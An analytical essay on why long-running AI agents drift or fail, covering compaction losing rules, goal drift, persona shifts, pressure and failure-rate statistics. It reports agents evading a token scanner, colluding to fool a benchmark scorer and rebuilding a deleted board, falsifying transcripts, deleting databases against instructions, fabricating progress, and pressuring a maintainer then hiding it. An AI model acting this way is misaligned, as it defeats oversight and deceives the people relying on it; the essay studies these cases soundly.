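The models might have become less accurate because the conversation grew longer or because it contained their own wrong answers. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The models they tested first were less accurate at turn 100 than at the beginning even when the history had no errors, so length mattered. Adding more errors to the history reduced their accuracy further. Much larger models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

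The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model learns from its training text to produce likely continuations, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. If self-conditioning causes the failures in a long run, they should cluster after earlier failures, and clearing the history should help. In the experiment, removing earlier turns reduced the effect, but asking the model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

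In the same study, however, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. But this task makes it unusually easy to recover from earlier errors, because the model always has the word list and can work out the total again. An agent whose notes say that a supplier is dishonest may not have the evidence to reassess that claim.

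An agent can also copy its own past behaviour after its goal has changed. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it had to pursue profit temporarily and then switch back. The researchers measured how far its investments departed from the main goal across 20 random variations of each set-up.

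The longer the agents had pursued profit, the worse they were at returning to their original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest conditions it sold the old ones slightly less thoroughly.

Two further tests suggest that habit mattered more than length. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They call this second result suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

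*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2025 study with newer models, and its results supersede some of the earlier findings. All the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of news and emails that pushed them towards the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. But many of the newer models went wrong when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually moved even further from the goal. Most reasoning models recognised the right goal, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it fully.

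An operator who upgrades an agent's model but keeps its history may therefore keep some of the old model's faults. The size of this effect depends on the task. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover test with agents that set the order of patients in a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

### How one false note becomes a fact

An agent's notes can cause trouble even if it never copies a bad habit. Shapira and colleagues report that OpenClaw loads the files containing the agent's instructions and user information into the context window on every turn. A false entry in one of these files will therefore be in the context window whether or not the agent looks for it.

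Suppose an agent does the buying for a small bakery. On Monday, it emails a flour supplier called Norwood to confirm an order. On Wednesday, it searches the inbox and finds no answer, because the mail filter has moved Norwood's reply to another folder. It writes in its notes, "Norwood has not replied."

On Thursday, the agent starts a new session with the note but no record of the search that produced it, so it can't tell that it looked in only one folder. It buys flour elsewhere at a higher price and writes, "Switched supplier because Norwood is unresponsive." The following Monday, the bakery's owner asks why costs have gone up. The agent finds two consistent entries, tells the owner that Norwood is unreliable, and records having done so. On Tuesday, Norwood's flour arrives, as the missing email promised. The delivery should correct the mistake, but the agent now has three entries against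 Norwood, so it records an unauthorised delivery and refuses to pay.

Suppose the agent started with even odds that Norwood was unreliable, and that a genuine report of trouble is four times as likely if a supplier is unreliable. One report would raise the probability to 80%, and three independent reports would raise it to over 98%. But the second and third entries follow from the first, which came from looking in the wrong folder, so none of them is evidence about Norwood and the probability should still be 50%.

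On Wednesday, somebody could have fixed the agent's notes by deleting one line. A week later, that would not have been enough, because other entries repeated the claim. If the agent had written "searched the main inbox only", a later session could have looked elsewhere. A rule that the agent must phone a supplier before dropping it would also have helped. Better reasoning might not have helped, because most of the agent's steps were sensible if the notes were true.

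Gemini 2.5 Pro misclicked for two weeks in the AI Village and blamed the software in its notes, which makes it the closest real case of an agent building up a false belief in its own notes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's escalating threats in Vending-Bench are a similar case, although its false belief built up in its messages to the supplier.

### Instructions that disappear

An agent's behaviour may also change because a rule is no longer in its context. If compaction removed the rule, violations should begin after a summary that omits it and stop when somebody puts it back. Rules that the scaffold sends with every call should not be lost this way.

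*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether compaction weakens the rules given to agents, using seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then did a series of harmless tasks, and finally got a request that would break the rule. No agent carried out the request while the rule was still in its context. After one compaction, agents carried it out in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when there was no rule at all, so compaction undid much of the rule's effect.

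Further tests on one model, GLM-5.1, support the idea that the missing rule was the cause. The model never broke the rule in a long conversation that the scaffold had not compacted. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. But the long conversation was only about 5,900 tokens, so these tests don't rule out that the model would obey less reliably in much longer ones. Chen cites work by Gamage (2026) in which models followed prohibitions less as conversations grew, even without compaction. OpenAI's training on instruction retention also suggests that models can neglect rules over a long run.

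Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which made the loss worse. The rule survived 88% of the time with a 300-word limit, but only 23% of the time with a 15-word limit. Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

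*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar difference in four settings where violations were common. Agents never violated the restrictions when the summary kept them, but did so 87% of the time when it left them out.

Agents lose more of their rules when compaction is repeated. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to keep safety rules in its summaries, 53% of the rules survived one round of compaction and 10% survived five. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same pattern on programming tasks that came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and nearly two from the tenth. Part of this increase may be because more of the later summaries came from GPT models, which compacted often and dropped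 more rules than Claude Opus 4.6.

Summaries are more likely to lose rules than the task itself. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of users' descriptions of what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. The agent can often work out what it was building by looking at its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may not be recorded anywhere else.

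This makes Summer Yue's account of her inbox quite believable, because summaries tend to drop instructions like hers to wait for approval. But a lost rule does not always explain misconduct in the same run. In Salle and colleagues' programming runs, cheating began before the first compaction, when the agents still had all the rules.

### Out of character

Training gives a language model a default character, usually a helpful assistant that knows it is an AI. An agent might behave strangely because it has moved away from that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shift inside three open models. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers computed as they process text, while the models played 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost. The difference between these activations and those recorded when the models behaved normally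 gave a scale for how close a model was to its default character.

When the researchers artificially pushed the models away from that end, the models became more likely to claim another identity. Qwen 3 32B often claimed to be human and invented birthplaces and years of work experience. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Claudius behaved similarly when it claimed to wear a blazer and when it talked overnight with Seymour Cash about "eternal transcendence". But Claude was not one of the three models, and nobody has published such measurements for Claudius.

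Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy, and when the user pressed them about AI self-awareness. The latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the scale. (That message also reflected the earlier conversation, so history may still have mattered.)

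If this is right, the subject of the conversation matters more than the number of days the agent has been running, and routine requests should bring the agent back into character. This may also explain why correcting Claudius didn't work. On 1 April, employees argued with it about whether it could wear clothes, and conversations about what a model really is were among those that moved Lu's models out of character. A routine request, such as one to reorder crisps, might have helped more.

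*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) found that agents' behaviour also changed during coding sessions. The researchers copied an agent's context at different points in 57 real sessions and asked each copy a few unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, models tended to say that they had no preferences. After a real session, they were more likely to name a language and give reasons. The researchers tried one session with 23 models and rated their style on a scale from 0 to 3. For 17 of them, the style was at least 0.3 points further from the usual assistant style after the session than after meaningless text of the same length.

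This appeared to contradict Lu and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A model can stay close to its usual character while it writes code and still answer a personal question less cautiously afterwards, for example by saying that it likes Python. Such an answer does not necessarily mean that the agent will misbehave. Ding and colleagues also found that the change often appeared by the first point they measured and did not steadily grow. Compaction did not reliably remove it, and text from an unrelated session had a similar effect. The agents were better at using their tools when they continued the same task, probably because they had useful context.

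Agents that talk only to each other may be more vulnerable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2024) in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. It also discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model settles into whatever style its training most reinforced. This explanation fits the conversations between Claudius and Cash better than most of the other cases, because no customers interrupted them at night.

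### People who keep asking

Some agents changed because people pressured them. Models learn to be helpful, and someone who keeps asking after a refusal can make compliance look like the helpful choice. Failures caused this way should depend on the number and wording of the requests, and should become rarer when people lose interest.

Arike and colleagues pressured the agents in their investment simulation by sending them critical news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders. When the agents had a plain instruction to maximise profit, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift considerably. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to the agents' helpfulness, for example by saying that a different strategy would help pension funds.

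The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted almost completely, which suggests that this weakness has diminished, at least for pressure of this kind. But these messages never directly ordered the agent to change its goal, and a real person can bargain, reword a request or pretend to be somebody else. Ash ran on a 2026 model and still reset its owner's mail software after a visitor kept asking.

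Even Ash may have complied because it received many requests, rather than because repetition wore it down. Ash refused about half of the harmful instructions that another researcher added to its "constitution". If each new wording has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will work 94% of the time, even if the agent's resistance never changes. To show that pressure had weakened Ash, the researchers would have to give the fourth wording to a fresh copy and see whether that copy refused more often than the original.

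### Training that rewards persistence

Training a model not to give up can also make it more dangerous as a run goes on, even if the model itself does not change during the run. Such a model would probably fail mostly when something blocks its way, and try more times than earlier models to get past the same obstacle.

OpenAI's NanoGPT case fits this explanation well, since the new model kept trying where earlier models gave up. It was equally persistent when it tried to get other systems' private solutions. According to OpenAI, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model's first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, which kept the whole token hidden from the scanner. Simply forgetting a rule would not explain why the model disguised the token.

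OpenAI's new model probably differed from the earlier ones in many ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. A better test would compare versions of one model before and after training on long tasks, with the same instructions and the same obstacle.

If this explanation is right, a possible cure for self-conditioning may also make agents harder to stop. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could protect reasoning models from the influence of their earlier mistakes by directing them towards success at the task. The same training might make newer agents try harder to get past barriers, even as they repeat fewer of their own errors.

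### Which explanation fits which case

In the table, "shown" means that the known facts establish the match. "Plausible" means that the explanation fits but nobody has isolated it, and "unsupported" means that the known facts give it little support or count against it.

| Case | Possible cause | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Time played no part | Shown | One call, with a token that would have worked in the first minute |
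| Mona's eggs for a kitchen without a stove | Time played no part | Shown | It happened in the first week and involved an ordinary mistake about equipment |
| Claudius ignores $100 for Irn-Bru | Time played no part | Shown | A single exchange was enough |
| Replit deletion | Exposure | Plausible | The agent had disregarded instructions well before the deletion |
| Replit deletion | Steady worsening over nine days | Unsupported | Fabrications were under way by day 4 |
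| Yue's inbox | Rule lost in compaction | Plausible | The rule worked on a small inbox, but nobody has published the summary |
| Luna's handbook | Rule stored but not consulted | Plausible | Luna applied it after a reminder, though the reminder was also a hint |
| Claudius claims to be human | Its own statements, or a shift in character | Plausible | Each claim supported the last, but there was only one run |
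| Claudius claims to be human | Length of the run | Unsupported | It ran for 16 more days with no second episode |
| Claudius and Cash talk all night | Shift in character | Plausible | No person interrupted them, and the style matches |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro believes it is trapped | Its own notes | Plausible | The notes kept its explanation alive, but only one copy ran |
| Haiku threatens a supplier (simulation) | Its own statements | Plausible | The demands grew while the facts stayed the same |
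| Vending-Bench breakdowns (simulation) | Full memory as the only cause | Unsupported | Some agents failed long before their memory was full |
| Ash resets its owner's mail | Pressure from a visitor | Plausible | It acted after repeated requests, but nobody tried a fresh copy |
| OpenAI's model posts to GitHub | Persistence from training | Plausible | Earlier models gave up, but may have differed in other ways |
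| Attack on Shambaugh | Gradual change | Unsupported | The post followed directly from the rejection |

Time played no part in any of the matches marked "shown". This is partly because such cases are easier to prove, since a mistake in the first week, or in a single exchange, can be explained without a gradual cause. To prove that notes or pressure changed an agent, somebody has to rerun it with only that one thing changed, and no operator has published such a test for any of these cases.

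### Is most drift just bad scaffolding?

A sceptic might say that agents do not really drift, and that most of these failures come from badly designed software around a capable model. Anthropic took a similar view of its first shop, concluding that Claudius was intelligent but had probably struggled because it lacked the scaffolding and tools to run a business.

Some experiments that changed only the scaffold support this. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations when a rule was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved, but increased them by 50 points when the same rule was an ordinary user instruction. Adding the rule again after every compaction also brought violations back to zero, and took only about 47 tokens. Shapira and colleagues fixed a simpler problem the same way. Their agent kept answering the same emails until they told it to reply only to unread ones.

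Rewording an instruction can also help, but some models benefit more than others. Menon and colleagues explicitly told the investment agent that it had to use its whole budget, including money tied up in shares it already owned. GPT-5-mini then followed its goal perfectly after taking over a drifting run, which it had struggled to do before. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all, so misunderstanding the instruction does not fully explain their drift.

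Experiments that changed only the model found differences in behaviour, which is evidence against the sceptic's view. Menon and colleagues put GPT-4o mini and newer models under the same pressure, and only GPT-4o mini drifted. Salle and colleagues used the same scaffold throughout, with a summarisation prompt that explicitly told the model to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex still left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. More elaborate scaffolding didn't improve the agents' scores. On a test of reproducing research papers, saving the complete history to a file made little difference to two models, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it.

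It is not always clear whether the model or the scaffold is responsible for an agent's behaviour. Chen had three models write summaries for one another. Agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of trials when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, whichever model was acting, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude wrote it. GLM itself broke the rule in 53% of trials after reading DeepSeek's summary, so its good record came from the summaries it wrote. An operator could fix this by changing the scaffold to use a different summariser, or a developer could train the model to write better summaries.

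The sceptic is therefore largely right that bad scaffolding explains lost rules and failures like Luna's that a scheduled reminder might prevent. It is a much weaker explanation for agents that cheat while the rules are still in their context, or that disguise a token to get it past a scanner. A stronger barrier could limit the damage in those cases, but it would not explain why the agent tried to get around it.

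The real deployments don't show which explanation is right, because the people running them usually changed several things at once. OpenAI retrained its model and added a monitor before restoring access, Andon Labs may have switched Luna's model before the dismissal, and the second phase of Project Vend changed the model, tools and instructions. Anthropic could have tried the new model with the old tools and the old model with the new tools, but that would have meant running two shops it expected to do worse.

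## Were the agents pursuing goals or losing coherence?

When an agent breaks a rule, it may be pursuing a goal that the rule hinders, or it may only be confused.

One argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on this difference. A system might behave well in nearly every situation, including all those its developers tested, and still pursue a harmful aim steadily and competently in a few rare ones. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, described one such possibility on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in which a model does nothing suspicious until it has enough power to succeed. If so, months of good behavior would be weak evidence of how the model would act once it had that power.

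If rare situations only confuse agents, the agents can still do serious harm, but they won't be carrying out a plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares such failures to industrial accidents. The study's summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Limiting an agent's access and having a person check its work protect well against accidents, but less well against an agent that keeps looking for ways around those safeguards.

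### Four tests

Nobody can observe a goal directly, but an agent that is pursuing one should leave signs in its log:

- it changes its means when something blocks it
- it keeps the same end across many steps
- it resists correction or works around it
- it acts for an end that nobody assigned

Only the last item on this list, pursuing an end nobody assigned, would suggest that an agent has a goal of its own. An agent can do everything else on the list while doing exactly the job it was given.

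*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a similar measure, a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari on which purely reactive behaviour scores lowest and keeping a goal despite distractions scores higher. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that consistently fails may have a goal and lack the ability to achieve it. That study therefore also looked for information about the goal in the model's activations, which nobody has done for the agents below.

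| Case | Changes its means when blocked | Keeps the same end | Resists or works around correction | Acts for an unassigned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius claims to be human | No: when told it could not deliver in person, it wrote to security | No: it dropped the claim after about a day | Partly: it rejected three corrections, but only by making new false claims | Unknown: nobody told it to be human, but no aim is visible behind the claim |
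| Replit deletion | Unknown: nothing blocked its access to the database | No: it destroyed data that its own app needed | Partly: it broke the freeze more than once, but had no barrier to work around | Unknown: Lemkin did not publish the full log |
| Luna's forgotten policy | Unknown: nothing blocked it | No: it stopped applying a policy it had written | No: it acted on the staff's reminder | No: managing staff was its job |
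| NanoGPT submission | Yes: it searched for a weakness in the sandbox | Yes: it tried to post publicly for about an hour | Yes for a technical barrier, unknown for a person's correction | No: the contest's instructions asked for a public post |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes: agents tried several ways to fool the scorer | Yes for the group, over about five days | Yes: agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI deleted it | Partly: passing was assigned, but some agents risked their own scores to help others |

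Claudius's false claims were consistent with one another, but they didn't bring it closer to any goal. Its goal might have been to get its late orders delivered, which was its job, but contacting security about a man in a blazer would not have helped.

The Replit agent's fabrications seem more purposeful than the deletion, because they all made the app look finished. The agent may have been trying to make its work appear successful, but only a log of its reasoning could show whether it meant to mislead Lemkin.

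In the Hugging Face case, the agents were clearly trying to fool the benchmark's scorer. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' attempts to swap the target programs for easier ones and to tamper with the logs and the grading itself. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and other agents passed its work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with it.

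The evidence about how the agents responded to correction comes from OpenAI's own researchers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI deleted the board, revoked credentials and rebuilt the system, and that the agents then recreated the board by another method. The agents may not have known that people had removed it on purpose. The agents also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to trick the automatic scorer, not a person.

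The closest thing to a goal that nobody assigned was agents helping one another. Some volunteered for experiments that, if unsuccessful, would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. This was often a small sacrifice, since recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that a volunteer had already spoiled its chances and had nothing to lose. Having little to lose doesn't explain why they helped, though. Wijk and colleagues attribute it partly to a general inclination to help "peers", which might be a trained habit of helpfulness directed at the wrong party. But they also quote an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to join.

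### What the Hot Mess study measured

The view that AI failures are mostly incoherent goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who objected that people who fear a superintelligent AI assume it will also be "supercoherent". He argued that humans are intelligent yet undermine themselves and change their objectives. He had one group of people rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

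He and Hägele's team later tried to measure this in models. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If a model chooses the same wrong answer all 30 times, its error is all bias. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for perfectly inconsistent ones.

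In the coding experiment, Hägele and colleagues ran each model 30 times on 500 programming tasks and checked the code with automatic tests. If a model passes a given test in a share p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the chance that a rerun would pass where one run failed. For example, a model that passes 27 times out of 30 has an error of 0.10, made up of 0.01 bias² and 0.09 variance, and an error-incoherence of 0.9.

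The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, wrote code, and answered questions such as whether they would accept changes to their training. In every setting, errors were more inconsistent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Errors were substantially more inconsistent in the longer attempts, but accuracy was about the same.

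Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones consistency stayed about the same or fell. The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it consistently.

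On multiple-choice questions, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Agents usually cannot use this method for actions that cannot be undone, such as emptying a database.

### What the critics dispute

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this definition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by "incoherent". By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is extremely coherent. He also says that bias can come from a lack of ability, whereas misalignment concerns are about what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. He considers the results on model size mixed at best and the conclusions about future AI unjustified, but he accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that error-incoherence increases with task length.

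One of the study's authors, replying to *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. Another apologised for the hasty blog post, which the team revised, but said the finding about length was extremely robust.

The narrower name matters for long runs because the study does not measure consistency within a run, which is where an agent would have to pursue a goal. In the simulated vending business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported its daily fee to the FBI in one run and made good money in three others. Its behaviour was inconsistent across runs, but most of what it did strangely in the bad run followed from the false belief that it had closed the business.

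The measure can also mislead about rare situations. Suppose an agent does its job in 999 runs out of 1,000 and pursues something harmful in the other. The formula gives an error-incoherence of 0.999, although the bad run was entirely purposeful. Thirty runs would have only a 3% chance of including a bad one. But if researchers restarted the agent 30 times from the history that led to the bad run, and it pursued the same thing every time, its error-incoherence would be zero. An author replied to RobertM that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently reach the wrong outcome, but this is true only if researchers test the model in situations where it deceives.

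Even the finding about length has another possible explanation. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one, so longer attempts might vary more because of the questions and not because the models lose coherence. This explanation applies less easily to code that either passes a test or fails it. But each coding attempt was limited to one hour and 250 messages, so none of these results measure how an agent behaves over a month.

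### Later tests

Other 2026 experiments found both inconsistent and stubborn behavior. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports the accident view. The same model completes a task in some runs and fails in others because chance variations lead it away from the steps that work.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence by asking agents for a set number of valid items, which a separate program counted. Agents repeated work, submitted duplicates and declared the job finished too early. In some settings, agents with standard scaffolds never completed a task, while a scaffold that tracked the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. Some of what looks like determination in an agent may therefore come from its scaffold.

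By contrast, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 held on to its goals too firmly. The model could switch when a better goal became available, but did so in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. These findings are compatible, because an agent can keep a goal and still lose track of its progress towards it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined when failed runs first went wrong. The first fault was usually a bad decision or a fabrication about the state of the task, and the median one came 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of 88 runs from one collection, it came before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive. An apparent change of aim late in a run may therefore result from an early false belief. The scaffold's output can also be misleading. In 45% of the hand-crafted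 failures in that collection, a content filter crashed the run and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Accident, shortcut or early sign?

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence doesn't explain every failure. They say an AI could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal it was trained for, and that such errors might come to dominate as models improve. Incoherence fits Claudius and Luna well but fits the NanoGPT submission poorly, since that agent spent an hour working on one thing.

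Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees the recent incidents as examples of an old problem in which machine-learning systems find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal while defeating its purpose. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She thinks calling this "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who gave capable agents the tools and access to do harm.

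Mitchell was commenting on incidents that included a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately allowed them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted outside the test's intended scope. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and pressed a volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. The agent kept the same goal while changing its methods and working around correction, but it did all this for the task it had been given, as Mitchell would expect. Her account is less complete for runs in which agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended.

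Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI scheming research company Apollo Research, is more worried by the same incidents. He points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though the developers have billions of dollars in incentives to prevent this. He also says the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

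If agents were ready to break limits in many different tasks, that would be a general tendency, even if people had assigned the aim of every task. A general goal would require more, such as agents on unrelated tasks working towards the same aim that nobody had assigned, and none of the five cases shows that.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that developers will run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", so he expects models to learn to cheat for a high score by the end of that period. Seizing power would help only with goals that take much longer to achieve, which he doesn't expect such training to produce by default, though he can't rule out that short-term deception will generalise. He also discounts many existing examples of scheming because the model seems to be playing an incompetent science-fiction villain or serving an arguably good aim.

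The Hugging Face attack began about five weeks after that interview came out. It largely fits his prediction, since the agents were trying to pass a test. It also shows that the goal of getting a good score by the end of the week can be enough to lead agents to attack another company.

An obvious objection to Shah is that runs are getting longer. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a copy of the transcript on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether training would stay so short. OpenAI has since written about models that may act on their own for weeks, but this describes how people use them and doesn't show how long their training runs last. If developers start rewarding results that take many months, Shah's argument will be much less reassuring.

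During the attack, some agents set traps that would send information about the scorer to the message board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. This could help only the agents that were still working, so it doesn't fit the idea that the agents were simply pursuing reward. Researchers could study this by giving agents a final score, leaving them time and access to the board, and counting how many keep helping others cheat.

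## How much can a few cases tell us about rare situations?

Some agents in the Hugging Face attack set traps that could help only other agents. One well-documented instance is enough to show that agents can do this. To show how often they do it, researchers would also need to count the runs in which agents set no such traps.

A case shows that an agent can do something only if the event really happened and the agent was responsible. Flux's owner shut it down because of an apparent loop, but a user had kept making the agents write more, so the case doesn't show that agents can cause such a loop themselves. A case also shows only what can happen in a particular set-up. Lemkin's trial showed that an agent with write access to a live database can delete it against instructions, but not what an agent with access only to test data might do.

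Some decisions require knowing only that a failure is possible. An operator can learn from the PocketOS deletion without knowing how common such deletions are, because limiting a login token takes little effort and could help prevent the loss of a company's database. But an insurer setting a premium needs to know how often failures happen, and so does a firm deciding whether to leave an agent alone for a month.

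### One failure, or none

Claudius ran one shop for about a month and had one episode of claiming to be human. If 2.5% of all such deployments included an episode like that, someone who watched a single deployment would have a 2.5% chance of seeing one. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes any lower rate as too unlikely to have produced the observation. It includes every higher rate, since even a rate of 100% fits the observation. One episode in one deployment is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

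Even the 2.5% figure holds only if the public would have heard about the deployment whatever happened in it. Suppose 10,000 firms each run a shop agent for a month, and a firm writes about it only if the agent claims to wear a blazer. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the public could still expect to hear of about one case. This problem affects Project Vend less, because Anthropic set it up as an experiment and also reported ordinary trading. It fully affects the PocketOS deletion, since nobody would have written about the agent's work in the staging environment if nothing had gone wrong.

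A system with no recorded failures may still fail more often than its record suggests. If each run had a 1% chance of failing, the exposure formula gives about a 5% chance that 300 independent runs would all go well, so 300 runs without a failure cannot rule out a 1% failure rate. At that rate, a million deployments would produce about 10,000 failures. The highest failure rate still plausible after a series of runs without failures is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

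| Observation | True failure rates compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 failure in 10 runs | 0.25% to 45% |
| 1 failure in 100 runs | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| No failures in 10 runs | 0 to 26% |
| No failures in 300 runs | 0 to 1% |
| No failures in 3 million runs | 0 to 1 in a million |

Few tests include enough runs to reach the lower rows of this table. With GPT-6 Astra, 300 runs of Vending-Bench 2 would cost $243,000, and 3 million runs would cost $2.4 billion.

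Failures in rare situations are harder still to measure, because the overall failure rate is the chance of meeting the situation multiplied by the chance of failing in it. If one run in 10,000 meets a certain situation and the agent always fails there, 300 runs have only a 3% chance of meeting it. Testers can use a known case to decide where to look. They could start 300 copies of an agent from the moment before the PocketOS deletion and estimate its chance of deleting the data to within about six percentage points. They would still not know how often other agents get into that position.

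### Copies that fail together

The calculation for 300 runs assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when they use the same model. Copies have the same weights and often similar instructions, so if one copy misreads an error message, the others will probably misread it too. Their outputs vary somewhat by chance, but most agents in Anthropic's branch-naming experiment still made the same choice.

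Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 copies in each of ten situations, and copies in the same situation always do the same thing. The tester then has ten observations, and the highest rate still possible is 26% instead of 1%. Real copies vary more, so the right figure lies between the two. The same reasoning applies to failures. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they ran mostly on one model and read the same message board, so they don't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence about agents.

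Correlation also changes what a given failure rate means. If a million deployments each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the total will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. If they all fail or all succeed together, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of a million. The average is 10,000 either way, but in the second case a long period without failures would be weak reassurance. Differences in tools, instructions and histories should keep real agents far from that extreme. Still, a change to a widely used model, or a new error message from a large hosting provider, could reach many of them in the same week.

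### How a failure becomes public

A journalist or database editor can record a failure only if somebody notices it and is willing to talk about it, and many organisations have good reasons to keep quiet. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared public AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These filings must describe risks that matter to investors. The paper had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed.

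The filings did better on system failures, which include malfunctioning agents, and covered the type of risk in 67% of those cases. But a warning to investors that AI agents might make errors is not a report of an actual error. Only 1% of the incidents led to a revision that referred to what had happened. The study also leaves out companies that aren't registered with the SEC, including most small firms.

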